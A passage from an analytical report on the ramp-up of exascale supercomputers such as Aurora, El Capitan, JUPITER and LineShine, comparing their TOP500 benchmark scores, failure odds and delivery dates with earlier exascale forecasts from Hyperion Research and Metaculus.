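Aurora's network sometimes briefly interrupts a connection, which Goto and colleagues call a "flap event". The messaging software then times out and tries again. The delay would be trivial in most programs, but to factorize a strip, HPL repeatedly runs collective operations across all 162 processes in one column of the grid, for example to find which of them holds the largest coefficient. If one process is late, the other 161 wait, and the delay can spread into the following rounds.

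The team replaced these collective operations with direct messages between pairs of processes in the first step of each strip, which is especially sensitive to delays. It kept the faster collective operations for the other steps. Before large jobs, staff also test the network to find slow nodes and unstable links.

They made other changes too. Each node has eight network cards, and the team reserved one card per CPU for row swaps and left the other three for broadcasts, so that the two kinds of traffic would not compete. Goto and colleagues grade most of their choices by the strength of the evidence:

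| Change | Intended effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the process grid | Keep arithmetic the limit for longer | Measured |
| Direct messages for the first step of a strip | Stop one delay from stalling a column | Seen in large runs, no controlled test |
| Longer message queues, fixed choice of network card | Avoid overflows and erratic speeds | Seen in large runs, no controlled test |
| Switching off unused GPU messaging features | Remove overhead | Reasoned |
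| Keeping each process's GPU, memory and network card on the same CPU | Avoid traffic between CPUs | Reasoned |
| Moving data while the GPUs compute | Keep the GPUs busy | Reasoned |

Even the "measured" entry is weaker evidence than it looks, because Goto and colleagues timed the phases with the grid they finally chose. Those timings show where the time went, but not how much slower another grid would have been. A proper comparison would have needed a second run at a similar scale. The record run alone took about 40,000 node-hours, and the team had the whole machine only for limited periods.

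So nobody can say how much each change contributed. Together they can't have raised the speed per node much, because it rose only 1.8% between the two runs. They may have mattered more for getting the larger run to finish.

A similar problem affects the one improvement Aurora made after May 2024. Its score on HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark, rose from 10.6 EF to 11.64 EF in November 2024. The clearest change was the use of special matrix circuits in the CPUs. Goto and colleagues put the gain at no more than 6.7% per node, based on 9,234 nodes in the first run and 9,500 in the second. But Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne’s Aurora supercomputer breaks exascale barrier* (2024) gives 9,500 nodes for the first run as well, which would raise the limit to 9.8%.

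### The odds of finishing

Adding nodes also made each HPL attempt more likely to fail. If the November 2023 run filled each node's memory to the same degree as the May 2024 run, it lasted about 3.4 hours and used 18,500 node-hours, less than half as many as the May run. A run on every node would last 4.7 hours and use almost 50,000 node-hours.

Aurora's failure rate during this period isn't public, so the table uses two rates from Frontier. The first is the 2024 rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per node-hour. The second is five times higher, and Graziani and colleagues used it to represent a machine early in its life. The survival formula gives the chances in the table.

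| Run | Length | Chance of finishing, 2024 Frontier rate | Chance of finishing, early-life rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,439 nodes | 3.4 hours | 69% | 16% |
| 9,234 nodes | 4.4 hours | 45% | 2% |
| 10,624 nodes | 4.7 hours | 37% | 0.7% |

At the early-life failure rate, a team with time for ten attempts would have an 82% chance of getting a score from half of the machine and a 17% chance of getting one from 87% of it. Submitting a score from half of Aurora in November 2023 therefore looks sensible. These estimates would also mean that Aurora's reliability improved a lot before the 87% run in May 2024, or that the team was lucky. Aurora's true failure rates could well be higher than these, because its nodes have six GPUs each and Frontier's have four.

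The successful run in May 2024 only loosely limits the failure rate. With a mean time between failures of one hour, a 4.4-hour run would finish about once in 78 tries. With 6.3 hours, it would finish half the time. Any mean time from about two hours upward is plausible, depending on how many runs crashed before one succeeded.

*Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the machine's failure rates are in line with those of recent large AI training clusters. The paper describes an automated system that counts each component's errors, runs diagnostics, attempts repairs in place and opens a ticket when a technician has to replace something. While nodes are idle or under maintenance, the system looks for chips that silently give wrong answers by running programs whose results should be identical to the last bit. It also runs a few randomly chosen tests before every job. Oak Ridge's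 experience casts some doubt on the tests before jobs, since its checks of under a minute caught nothing in the last six months of its data.

### The dispute over two exaflops

When Aurora's score of 1.012 EF was announced at a conference in Hamburg in May 2024, many people thought it was about half of what they had been promised. According to insideHPC's *At ISC 2024* (2024), Rick Stevens, an associate director of Argonne, told reporters that two exaflops was the theoretical peak and had never been the laboratory's performance target. He blamed a former Intel executive for the misunderstanding.

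Stevens was right that the two-exaflop figure was a peak. Intel's June 2023 statement called it "a theoretical peak performance of more than two exaflops", but also said that Aurora would "achieve" this on entering the TOP500, although no machine achieves its theoretical peak. By October insideHPC had dropped the word "peak" and expected Aurora to be the first system to "deliver" two exaflops or close to it. In November TOP500 (2023) wrote that the finished machine would reportedly exceed Frontier with a peak of 2 EF, a few lines after giving Frontier's measured score of 1.194 EF.

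Even the peak depends on the assumed clock speed. Allen and colleagues report that each GPU can complete 32,768 operations per clock cycle at 64 bits and can run at up to 1.6 GHz, which gives 52 TF per GPU and 3.3 EF for all 63,744 of them. The listed peak of 1.98 EF implies a clock of about 0.9 GHz, close to the GPUs' actual speed during heavy 64-bit work, when their power limit holds the clock down.

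Most of the gap between peak and score was there before any network was involved:

| | TF per node |
|---|---|
| Listed peak | 186 |
| Matrix multiplication on the six GPUs | 175 |
| HPL on a single node | 139 |
| HPL on 9,234 nodes | 110 |

Stevens also pointed out that the peak includes the CPUs, but the CPUs explain only a small part of the gap. Allen and colleagues measured 2.9 TF on each of a node's two CPUs, which together make up about 3% of the node's total. They report 145 TF for HPL on a single node, slightly higher than Goto and colleagues' 139 TF.

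The other nine systems in the top ten that month reached 64% to 82% of their peak. Aurora reached a smaller fraction than any of them, even counting only the nodes that ran. This is evidence against Stevens's claim that other machines reach a similar fraction.

Stevens expected a higher score once the remaining blades were included. He said they made up 11% of the machine, though the HPL run left out 13%. At 109.6 TF per node, all 10,624 nodes would reach 1.16 EF. The next table shows the speed per node that a full-machine run would have needed to reach other scores.

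| Score with all nodes (EF) | TF needed per node | Share of single-node HPL speed (139 TF) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 (speed of the May 2024 run) | 110 | 79% |
| 1.206 (Frontier, June 2024) | 114 | 82% |
| 1.353 (Frontier, November 2024) | 127 | 92% |
| 1.5 | 141 | 102% |
| 2.0 | 188 | 135% |

Adding the missing nodes would not have been enough to put Aurora ahead of Frontier in June 2024, but adding them and raising the speed per node by 4% would have. By November, Aurora could not have passed Frontier without a very large improvement. Earl Joseph of Hyperion Research agreed with Stevens that Aurora would never reach 2.0 EF, which is slightly above its listed peak, but thought it would eventually pass 1.5 EF. To do that, the nodes running together would each have had to be faster than the single node Goto and colleagues measured alone, and to reach 97% of the higher single-node speed from Allen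 and colleagues.

Addison Snell, who runs the analyst firm Intersect360 Research, told insideHPC that the industry had generally expected Aurora to beat Frontier. That was reasonable, since Aurora's peak was 1.98 EF in June 2024 and Frontier's was 1.71 EF. AIwire (2024) reported that Snell suspected the GPUs were holding Aurora back, because the two machines share the same type of network and Aurora is less energy-efficient. Single-node figures support this: an Aurora node running alone does about 36 billion operations per joule at its 4 kW power limit, while Frontier managed 53 billion across the whole machine. The lower efficiency doesn't show that anything was broken, because an Intel GPU that needs more energy per operation would produce the same numbers when working perfectly.

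### Opening to users, and the scores nobody updated

ALCF had planned to open Aurora to its users in 2024. A few early science teams started work on it in 2023, but production didn't begin until January 27, 2025, according to Allen and colleagues. That was ten years after the contract and 19 months after the last blade was installed. Frontier took about as long, opening to all user programs 18 months after its last cabinet was installed.

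TOP500 called the May 2024 score preliminary, but Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) still gives the same 1.012 EF for the November 2026 list. Goto and colleagues explain that Argonne made no full-system submissions after November 2024 because it gave the large blocks of machine time to science projects. Oak Ridge, by contrast, improved Frontier's score three times, starting in the month the machine opened to all its users.

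Aurora's score therefore stopped rising before the number of nodes in use did. Allen and colleagues report running several programs on 10,240 nodes, 96% of the machine. At the record run's speed per node, 10,240 nodes would score 1.12 EF on HPL, 11% above the official figure. For forecasters, the unchanged score since May 2024 is mostly evidence of how Argonne used its machine time.

Aurora's score on HPCG, a benchmark that stresses memory and communication, came from an even smaller part of the machine. It reached 5.6 PF on 4,096 nodes, fewer than 40% of the total. In June 2024 TOP500 reported that the team planned a full-system run for the next list, but its entry for Aurora still shows the partial score. If the speed per node held up, the full machine would reach about 14.6 PF, slightly more than Frontier's 14.05 PF on the same list. The published scores therefore make Aurora look less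 than half as fast as Frontier on this kind of work, which is probably wrong.

Some of Aurora's hardware was still not in full use long after production began. Its storage system has 1,024 servers, but users can reach only 377 of them, according to a 2026 talk by Argonne's Kevin Harms cited in Lockwood's technical notes on large supercomputers. The plan is to give users 800 eventually. The limit can slow down programs that save large amounts of data, but it doesn't affect the HPL score because HPL hardly uses storage.

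## El Capitan, JUPITER and LineShine: first scores and later ones

Aurora's score understates the machine's performance because Argonne stopped submitting new ones. The timing of a first submission can also make scores misleading. El Capitan's score rose 4% in its first year on the TOP500 and JUPITER's rose 26% in five months, while LineShine's has not risen since its debut in June 2026. These differences mostly reflect how far along each machine was when its operator first submitted a score.

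### El Capitan: a gain of 4 percent

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, mainly simulates nuclear weapons for the U.S. government. It ranked first in TOP500's *November 2024* (2024) with a score of 1.742 EF. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists a new score of 1.809 EF.

The listed core counts show how many nodes ran. According to a calculation in The Next Platform's *AMD Now Has More Compute On The Top500 Than Nvidia* (2024), the first run used 43,808 of AMD's MI300A chips, which combine a CPU and a GPU. At four chips to a node, that makes 10,952 nodes with 1,008 cores each. Dividing the 2025 core count by 1,008 gives exactly 11,250 nodes. The machine itself also grew slightly. In *El Capitan*, Lockwood counts 87 cabinets of 128 nodes at the debut and 88 a year later, and thinks the extra one was the original test system.

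| | November 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the run | 10,952 | 11,250 |
| Nodes in the machine | 11,136 | 11,264 |
| Rmax (PF) | 1,742 | 1,809 |
| Speed per node (TF) | 159.1 | 160.8 |
| Rpeak (PF) | 2,746 | 2,821 |
| HPL efficiency | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Power per node (kW) | 2.70 | 2.64 |

The 298 extra nodes account for about 71% of the 67 PF gain. Speed per node rose only 1.1%, compared with about 9% in Frontier's first year on the list.

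One reason for the small gain is that El Capitan was already working well when it got its first score. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) reports that the compute blades arrived between March and May 2024, administrators got access in June, and Livermore accepted the machine in October. Acceptance came five months after the last blade arrived, compared with 14 months after the last cabinet arrived for Frontier.

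TOP500's publication schedule also hid part of El Capitan's ramp-up. The last blades were still arriving when the spring list came out in May 2024, so Livermore's first chance to submit the whole machine was in November. By then it had passed acceptance tests that included HACC and LAMMPS, the two programs Oak Ridge used to look for defective parts when Frontier was already on the list. Livermore had accepted El Capitan the month before The Next Platform predicted that its efficiency would rise in 2025 "as the system works its way towards acceptance". The efficiency rose by less than one percentage point.

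Experience probably helped. HPE had already built Frontier with AMD chips and the same Slingshot network, and Livermore had been running a test system for El Capitan since 2022. But the shared builder and network can't be the whole explanation, because Aurora has both and had a much harder start.

Livermore also had small machines with the final chips. Stiller (2024), in *Supercomputer*, reports that a slice of El Capitan with about a hundredth of its eventual speed ranked 46th in mid-2024, level with two sister systems, rzAdams and Tuolumne. According to a reader's comment under The Next Platform's article, rzAdams improved from 19.6 PF to 24.4 PF by November, or from 61% to 76% of its peak, apparently with no new hardware. Stiller also lists rzAdams in 49th place, two places above a 24 PF machine, which supports this. That 24% rise is as large as Frontier's whole gain, and it came on a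 single cabinet while HPE and Livermore were still preparing El Capitan. If El Capitan's first run used any of the same software improvements, they would not show up as a gain in its own record.

Despite the small gain, El Capitan probably still has room to improve. Bronis de Supinski, Livermore's chief technologist, told Stiller that hardly any work had gone into optimizing Linpack. Each node in rzAdams reached about 191 TF in November 2024, and El Capitan's nodes were at 84% of that a year later. At rzAdams's speed, 11,250 nodes would score 2.14 EF. El Capitan won't reach that score because a full-scale run always loses some performance to the network, but more tuning could probably raise its score by more than 4%. By Lockwood's figures, El Capitan also draws only about 30 MW on HPL out of a possible 34.8 MW, which may mean that its chips spend part of the run waiting for data.

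Livermore also needed the machine for other work. In November 2024, Tom's Hardware's *AMD-powered El Capitan is now the world's fastest supercomputer with 1.7 exaflops* reported that the laboratory planned one more full-scale HPL run before moving El Capitan to a classified network. The machine moved in March 2025, but the June 2025 list still had the old HPL score. The new score appeared eight months after the move.

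*Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025) describes a six-hour session in which a physics team had El Capitan to itself, shortly before the machine's classified work began. Some nodes were out of service, so the team had 10,752 available, 97% of the total and 200 fewer than in the HPL run.

### JUPITER: mostly installation

JUPITER, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, entered the TOP500 list in June 2025 with a score of 793.4 PF, which TOP500 described as a preliminary result from a partial system. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* (2025) later gave a score of 1.000 EF and called the machine fully installed and operational.

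TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* lists 4,801,344 cores for both scores, which is the total for all 5,884 nodes, so the core count doesn't show how much of the machine ran. Jülich staff reported the actual node counts. The June run used 4,650 nodes, according to a post by Andreas Herten that Lockwood cites, and the November run used 5,735, according to *Building JUPITER* (Herten, Badwaik and Bode, 2025).

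| | June 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the run | 4,650 | 5,735 |
| Share of all nodes | 79% | 97% |
| Rmax (PF) | 793.4 | 1,000.2 |
| Speed per node (TF) | 170.6 | 174.4 |
| Rpeak (PF) | 930 | 1,226 |
| HPL efficiency | 85% | 82% |
| Run time | 1 h 47 min | about 2 h 7 min |

The November run time follows from the matrix size (N = 22,536,192) and the score.

The 1,085 extra nodes account for about 90% of the gain, so JUPITER's rise came mainly from installation, as Aurora's did. heise online's *Forschungszentrum Jülich celebrates Europe's first Exaflops Supercomputer* (2025) reports that Jülich put further modules into operation and optimized the system after June. The optimization raised the speed per node by at most 2.2%, and possibly by less, because a larger matrix may account for some of the increase. The run time implies that the June matrix had about 19.7 million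 rows and took up about 667 gigabytes per node, compared with 708 gigabytes for the November matrix.

JUPITER needed that 2.2% to reach an exaflop with the 5,735 nodes it used in November. At the June speed per node, they would have scored 979 PF. The actual score was 1,000.184 PF, which passed the threshold by about the output of one node. If the November run had used all 5,884 nodes, JUPITER would have just passed an exaflop even at the June speed.

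JUPITER has less room for tuning than El Capitan seems to have. *JUPITER* (von St. Vieth, 2025) reports an HPL speed of 47.5 TF on a single GPU, or 190 TF for a node's four GPUs. The machine's nodes ran at 90% of that speed in June and 92% in November. If every node ran at the full 190 TF, JUPITER would score 1.12 EF, so its record will probably never rise by more than about 12%.

The listed efficiency fell even though the nodes got faster, as also happened with Aurora. The June peak works out to exactly 200 TF for each of the 4,650 nodes in the run. The November peak is higher per node whether it covers 5,735 nodes or all 5,884, so the two efficiencies are not based on the same peak per node.

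JUPITER's score of one exaflop didn't mean that regular production had begun. The machine was inaugurated on September 5, 2025, according to EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025), but in December Herten and colleagues still described its early access projects as being in pre-production. Some early users had already run very large jobs, including a climate simulation that used 20,480 of the machine's 23,536 GPUs and covered 145 simulated days per real day.

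### LineShine: a ramp-up nobody outside saw

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, first appeared on the TOP500 list in June 2026 at 2.198 EF, 22% ahead of El Capitan. Its score was the same in November.

TOP500 lists LineShine as installed in 2025. A month before the debut, TechNode's *China unveils GPU-free LineShine supercomputer with 2.45 million domestic CPU cores* (2026) reported that Shenzhen had deployed 20,480 two-processor nodes with a performance of up to 1.54 EF. PC Gamer's *China's upcoming all-CPU supercomputer plans to add an extra 47,000 processors* had described a second construction phase. Lockwood now lists 23,552 nodes, which would hold 47,104 processors, but calls the full size "a bit mysterious". TOP500's core count implies 22,680 nodes, 96% of Lockwood's total.

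The 1.54 EF figure is weak evidence of a ramp-up because it is unclear whether it was an HPL score. It could equally come from a scientific program or from lower-precision arithmetic. If it was an HPL score from 20,480 nodes, LineShine's score rose by 43% before its first listing, with 11% more nodes and 29% more speed per node.

The HPL run itself is better evidence. According to Lockwood, it took 16,181 seconds (4.5 hours), which on 22,680 nodes is about 102,000 node-hours, 2.5 times as many as Aurora's record run. At Frontier's 2024 failure rate, a run of that size would have a 13% chance of finishing. At the early-life rate, which is five times higher, the chance would be about 1 in 27,000. LineShine's nodes have no GPUs and may fail less often than Frontier's. Even so, a brand-new machine of this size would be very unlikely to complete the run, so engineers had probably spent months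 finding and replacing bad parts.

LineShine's efficiency also looks like that of a mature machine. It reached 80% of its peak in its first listed run, close to the 82% of Fugaku, a Japanese machine that also uses only CPUs and led the list from 2020 to 2022. Adding the remaining nodes at the same speed would raise LineShine's score to only 2.28 EF, so the unchanged score in November 2026 is unsurprising.

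Scientists were also using LineShine before the public ranking. Lei Kai of the Shenzhen Computer Federation, quoted in Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026), said it had already supported work in ocean science, drug discovery, brain science and other fields. LineShine almost certainly had a ramp-up, but its length is unknown. If the whole machine was installed during 2025, about 6 to 18 months passed before the listing. Frontier reached its first score 7 months after its last cabinet was installed and opened to users after 18 months, so LineShine could have been faster or slower than Frontier.

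### Chinese machines that never appeared

LineShine is the first Chinese machine to lead the list since Sunway TaihuLight in 2017, but it is probably not China's first exascale machine. The Next Platform's *To Exascale And (Maybe) Beyond!* describes two that the publication has known about since 2021. Tianhe-3, in Guangzhou, has an estimated peak of 2.05 EF, and OceanLight, in Wuxi, has one of 1.5 EF. The Next Platform called these peaks its "best guess" in November 2024, and neither machine has an official HPL score.

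The five listed exascale machines reach between 51% and 82% of their peaks on HPL. At those ratios, Tianhe-3 would score between 1.0 and 1.7 EF and OceanLight between 0.8 and 1.2 EF, so Tianhe-3 would very likely count as an exascale machine and OceanLight might not. If Tianhe-3 was fully working in 2021, it probably passed an exaflop before Frontier did in May 2022, but no public measurement confirms this.

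The evidence for further machines is weaker. The Next Platform mentions one built by the Chinese company Sugon, possibly with a variant of an AMD processor. From a table that Hyperion Research presented in 2024, it also inferred that a fourth machine was already running and that a fifth was due for acceptance that year. It guessed that all five together had a peak "well above 10 exaflops". Tianhe-3 and OceanLight would supply 3.55 EF of that, so the other three would have to average more than 2.15 EF each, which is more than Tianhe-3's peak. That is possible, but no public evidence supports it. LineShine doesn't fit as the fourth machine, because TOP500 dates its installation to 2025, and it could be the fifth only if that machine was delayed.

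Tom's Hardware attributes the secrecy to fear of U.S. sanctions. China's smaller machines have also been disappearing from the list. In June 2025 China had 46 entries, none of them new, down from 63 six months earlier. Shenzhen's submission of LineShine broke with this pattern and, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, ended "years of Chinese absence". In November 2026, TOP500 (2026) noted that no other big Chinese system had been reported.

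### Operators choose the starting point

The TOP500 accepts submissions twice a year, and an operator can enter a partial machine, wait until it is complete or not enter at all. The gain a machine shows on the list therefore depends on when its operator first submits. JUPITER's score rose 26% between June and November 2025. If Jülich had waited until November to submit, the list would show no gain, and JUPITER would appear to have reached full performance immediately. Jülich had also entered an early part of the machine in November 2024, which scored 83 PF and ranked 18th. The score rose twelvefold in the year after that entry.

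JUPITER's early entry gave Europe a place near the top of the Top500 while the machine was still unfinished. Shenzhen waited until it could take first place. Some operators of large AI clusters don't submit scores at all. ServeTheHome's *El Capitan Towers Above the Top500* (2024) pointed out that nobody had run Linpack on Colossus, xAI's cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs.

A short ramp-up on the list can therefore mean either a fast start or a late first submission. Installation and acceptance dates can show which it was, but the scores alone can't. Livermore's published dates show that El Capitan's start was fast. Shenzhen has not published comparable dates for LineShine, so its flat record shouldn't count as evidence that a two-exaflop machine can skip the ramp-up. Forecasters who average the listed gains of all five machines would mix engineering progress with submission habits, and would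 probably underestimate how long a new machine takes to reach full performance.

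## Exascale forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasts have nearly always predicted exascale computing earlier than it appeared on the TOP500 list. A machine can be missing from the list because it arrived late, because it arrived but didn't yet work well enough to post a high score, or because its owner never submitted one. Correcting a forecast for slow ramp-up accounts only for the delay after a machine arrives. The public dates are good enough to separate ramp-up from late delivery for Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER, but mostly not for China's machines.

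### Exascale by 2018

In June 2008, when the first petaflop machine topped the TOP500 list, HPCwire (2008) discussed when an exaflop machine might follow. Extrapolating from the list suggested the end of the 2010s, and 2018 seemed "ambitious but not unrealistic". The first teraflop machine entered the list in 1997 and the first petaflop machine in 2008, so another thousandfold increase at the same pace would have come in 2019.

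The U.S. Department of Energy's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing* describes a December 2009 workshop held to identify the challenges to "building exascale computers by 2018".

*Contrary bets on a computational future*, in Scientific Computing World, called 2019 the widely expected date for an exascale machine. Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory bet Thomas Lippert, who headed the Jülich supercomputing center, that none would exist by 2019. According to the article, they doubled the stakes to $2,000 at a conference in June 2011. In an interview with NERSC, his laboratory's computing center, Simon gave the terms as an Rmax above one exaflop by November 2019. Simon won the bet, and in November 2021 the fastest machine on the list, Japan's Fugaku, was still at 442 PF. Lippert's center passed an exaflop in November 2025, six years after the deadline.

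Frontier reached an exaflop in May 2022, 41 months after the end of 2018. The record run came only seven months after its last cabinet arrived, so ramp-up explains little of the 41-month miss. Unsubmitted scores explain perhaps a year of it, if one of China's unlisted machines passed an exaflop in 2021. The rest of the delay occurred because nobody had the hardware. Even Aurora, as first ordered for 2018, was planned to peak at only 180 PF.

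The early forecasters were too pessimistic about power and Linpack run times. HPCwire's article cited estimates of about 120 megawatts for an exascale machine, give or take 50%. Frontier drew 21 megawatts in its first exaflop run, and even LineShine draws 42. Simon worried that a Linpack run already tied up a whole petascale machine for 25 to 30 hours. The exascale runs took two to five hours, because the new machines have much less memory relative to their speed, so they solve a smaller matrix for their speed.

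### Hyperion's forecast for 2021 to 2025

Hyperion Research distinguished a "peak" exaflop from a sustained one, which it defined as one exaflop of 64-bit performance on a real application. In September 2018 it projected that China would reach a peak exaflop by 2020 and the United States in 2021, and that no country would reach a sustained exaflop before 2021 (Feldman, 2018, *Hyperion Provides Update to Exascale Efforts in US, China, Japan, and Europe*). Bob Sorensen of Hyperion already doubted the Chinese date and thought 2021 or 2022 more likely. Feldman judged the U.S. plans to be among the most stable. Aurora, the first machine in those plans, opened to its users in 2025.

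Hyperion published its fullest forecast nine months later. In *Projected Major Near Exascale and Exascale Roll Outs and Revenues 2020-2025*, Joseph, Conway and Sorensen (2019) estimated how many large machines each region would accept in each year. They stressed that they were counting "fully accepted" systems, many of which would be installed 6 to 12 months earlier. The table includes only the machines they called exascale, leaving out "pre-exascale" and "near-exascale" ones, and adds the machines whose TOP500 score first passed 1 EF in each year.

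| Year | United States | China | European Union | First listed above 1 EF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2022 | 2 | 1–2 | 0 | Frontier |
| 2023 | 1–2 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Aurora, El Capitan |
| 2025 | 1 | 2 | 1–2 | JUPITER |
| Total | 6–7 | 5–6 | 3–4 | 4 |

The rows total 14 to 17 machines. In their text, Joseph and colleagues put the totals at about six for the United States, about six for China and three to four for the European Union. When the period ended, the TOP500 list had four exascale systems, three in the United States and one in Europe. LineShine became the fifth in June 2026.

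The two sides of the table measure slightly different things. Acceptance came a month before the first listing for El Capitan and seven months after it for Frontier. The forecast also sets no numerical threshold for "exascale", though its text refers to sustained performance on 64-bit workloads. The Next Platform's *Exascale Spending To Energize HPC Market Through 2025* (2019) warned that not all of the U.S. machines would reach an exaflop on Linpack, and that possibly none of the Chinese ones would. But these differences could account for at most one or two machines in the gap between 14 and four.

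One accurate prediction came from Joseph and colleagues, who expected Japan to accept Post-K, later named Fugaku, in 2021 and classed it as near-exascale. Fugaku scored 0.44 EF on HPL.

### Late, slow or missing

The Next Platform's article identified the two American machines in Hyperion's 2022 row as Frontier and Aurora. It also treated the dates as the years machines would enter production, whereas Hyperion's own note defines them as years of acceptance. Oak Ridge accepted Frontier in December 2022, so the forecast for that machine was right by Hyperion's definition. If the date meant production, the forecast was four months early.

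Frontier also came closer to missing its forecast than that result suggests. Its last cabinet arrived in October 2021, three months late, and acceptance took another 14 months, longer than the 6 to 12 months Hyperion allowed. The forecast was still correct because it specified only the year, and acceptance came in the last month of that year. El Capitan was accepted five months after its last blades arrived, one month less than Hyperion's minimum. The average for the two machines, nine and a half months, falls within Hyperion's range.

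Aurora missed by much more, partly because of late delivery and partly because of a longer wait between installation and production. Production began in January 2025, 25 months after the end of 2022. To be ready by December 2022 with the 6 to 12 months of lead time Hyperion had allowed, Aurora would have needed its last blade between December 2021 and June 2022. Technicians installed it in June 2023, so delivery was 12 to 18 months late. Production began 19 months after that, 7 to 13 months longer than Hyperion had allowed.

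| Assumed lead | Late delivery | Slow ramp-up | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 13 months | 25 months |
| 12 months | 18 months | 7 months | 25 months |

Late delivery caused between half and three quarters of Aurora's delay. The share attributed to ramp-up may be a little too high, because Argonne may have accepted the machine before it opened.

Almost all of JUPITER's delay came before the machine was complete. Hyperion expected Europe to accept its first exascale system in 2023, but JUPITER was still incomplete in June 2025 and passed an exaflop that November. Feldman reported in 2018 that Europe's dates were slipping because of a decision to develop European processors. Waiting for a European processor probably doesn't fully explain the delay, because the part of JUPITER that passed an exaflop uses Nvidia chips.

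About three American machines and two or three European ones that Hyperion expected by 2025 are still not on the list a year later. Slow ramp-up can't be the reason, unless the machines exist and their problems have been kept secret. It is also unlikely that operators withheld their scores, because even Livermore, which built El Capitan for nuclear weapons work, submitted one. The simplest explanation is that governments ordered fewer machines than Hyperion expected or ordered them later. The Next Platform wrote of "potentially six" American machines, which was more cautious than Hyperion's table.

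China makes up the largest part of the gap, with five or six machines forecast and none listed by the end of 2025. Some of this gap clearly comes from results not being submitted. In November 2021 TOP500 mentioned reports of several Chinese exaflop-level systems, but no results had been submitted for any of them. A year later HPCwire counted at least two, both known from papers written for the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award. They are probably Tianhe-3 and OceanLight. If so, Hyperion was right that China would have one or two exascale machines by 2022, and if anything expected them a year too late.

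Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap for China comes from secrecy. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China was known to have several exascale-class systems but gave no number. The Next Platform has guessed five. If that is correct, Hyperion's total for China was nearly right, and this forecast was one of its most accurate, even though it looks the worst against the TOP500. If China had only Tianhe-3 and OceanLight, plus LineShine by the end of 2025, two or three of the forecast machines were late or never built. No public evidence shows how long the unlisted machines took to reach full performance, so their ramp-up can't be estimated.

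Hyperion has since acknowledged that its dates were slipping. Its October 2025 *Market Update* slides (Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues, 2025) listed "Exascale system acceptances are seeing delays" among concerns about the market, and the May 2026 *Market Update* (Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the sentence word for word. Neither presentation names the machines or gives a reason. An acceptance can be late because parts arrived late or because the finished machine kept failing its tests. Both presentations separately list supply problems, for GPUs in 2025 and for GPUs, memory and solid-state drives in 2026, which suggests that late delivery is at least part of the reason.

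### Metaculus and the combined score of the list

Other forecasts concerned the total performance of all 500 machines on the TOP500 list. Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts about the future. Most of its forecasts given here are medians, with half of the combined forecast above and half below. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of the performance (in exaFLOPS)* covers several dates, and the results for the first three were 2.8, 3.04 and 4.86 EF. These match the TOP500's totals for June 2021 (2.79 EF), November 2021 and November 2022.

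The combined performance of the TOP500 systems was 4.86 EF in November 2022, up from 4.40 EF six months earlier, according to both TOP500 and HPCwire. One version of the Metaculus question wrongly gives the November 2022 total, its third result, as 7.82 EF.

Forecasters answered in early 2021, when the latest total was 2.43 EF.

| List | Median forecast (EF) | Middle half of the forecast (EF) | Actual total (EF) | Median too high by |
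|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 3.17 | 2.90–3.76 | 2.79 | 14% |
| November 2021 | 4.07 | 3.44–4.68 | 3.04 | 34% |
| November 2022 | 5.42 | 4.72–6.17 | 4.86 | 12% |

The 2021 figures are medians of the community's forecasts. The 2022 figure is Metaculus's own weighted combination, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

All three medians were too high, and in 2021 the results fell below even the lower quartile. Two related questions, one about growth in the total and one about the fastest machine, also resolved below the median. Forecasters expected the total to grow by an average of 51% a year over the three years to November 2023, but Metaculus' *What will the mean of the year-over-year growth rate of the sum* resolved at 38%. Five misses out of five is weaker evidence of general optimism than it appears, because the questions overlap heavily and one late machine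 could cause several of the misses. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an earlier analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI that found only weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias toward faster progress.

The late machine was probably Frontier. The median forecast for the November 2021 list total was 1.03 EF too high. Adding Frontier's first score of 1.10 EF would have raised the total to about 4.14 EF, slightly above the median. When Frontier joined the list in June 2022, it accounted for 81% of that half-year's growth, which TOP500 put at 1.36 EF.

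Frontier arrived late and then took seven months to reach an exaflop, and either delay alone would probably have kept it off the November 2021 list. If its last cabinet had arrived on schedule in July, the same seven months would have put the first exaflop in February 2022. The cabinet actually arrived in October, which left Oak Ridge about two weeks before the cutoff to get a score, an unrealistic target for a machine that had never run as a whole. To make the list, Frontier needed to arrive on time and be working properly in under four months.

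The June 2021 miss can't be attributed to any particular cause. Frontier wasn't due yet, and the largest new machine on that list was Perlmutter at Lawrence Berkeley, with 65 PF. Reaching the median forecast would have taken almost six more machines of that size. Submitting one Chinese exascale machine would also have been enough, if one had been running by then. Or the forecasters may have expected too much growth among the hundreds of smaller systems.

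The November 2022 total fell 0.56 EF short of the median forecast, and dividing that gap between late delivery, ramp-up and non-submission would be guesswork. Frontier's later improvement was worth 0.25 EF, so faster tuning would have closed less than half of the gap. Aurora, which some observers still expected in 2022, would have added about 1 EF. Tianhe-3 and OceanLight would have added 1.8 to 2.9 EF together if they ran HPL as efficiently as the listed exascale machines. With all of these included, the total would have been 7.9 to 9.0 EF, far above the forecast's upper quartile of 6.17 EF. The forecasters evidently weren't counting on all of them, but the forecast doesn't show which ones they had discounted.

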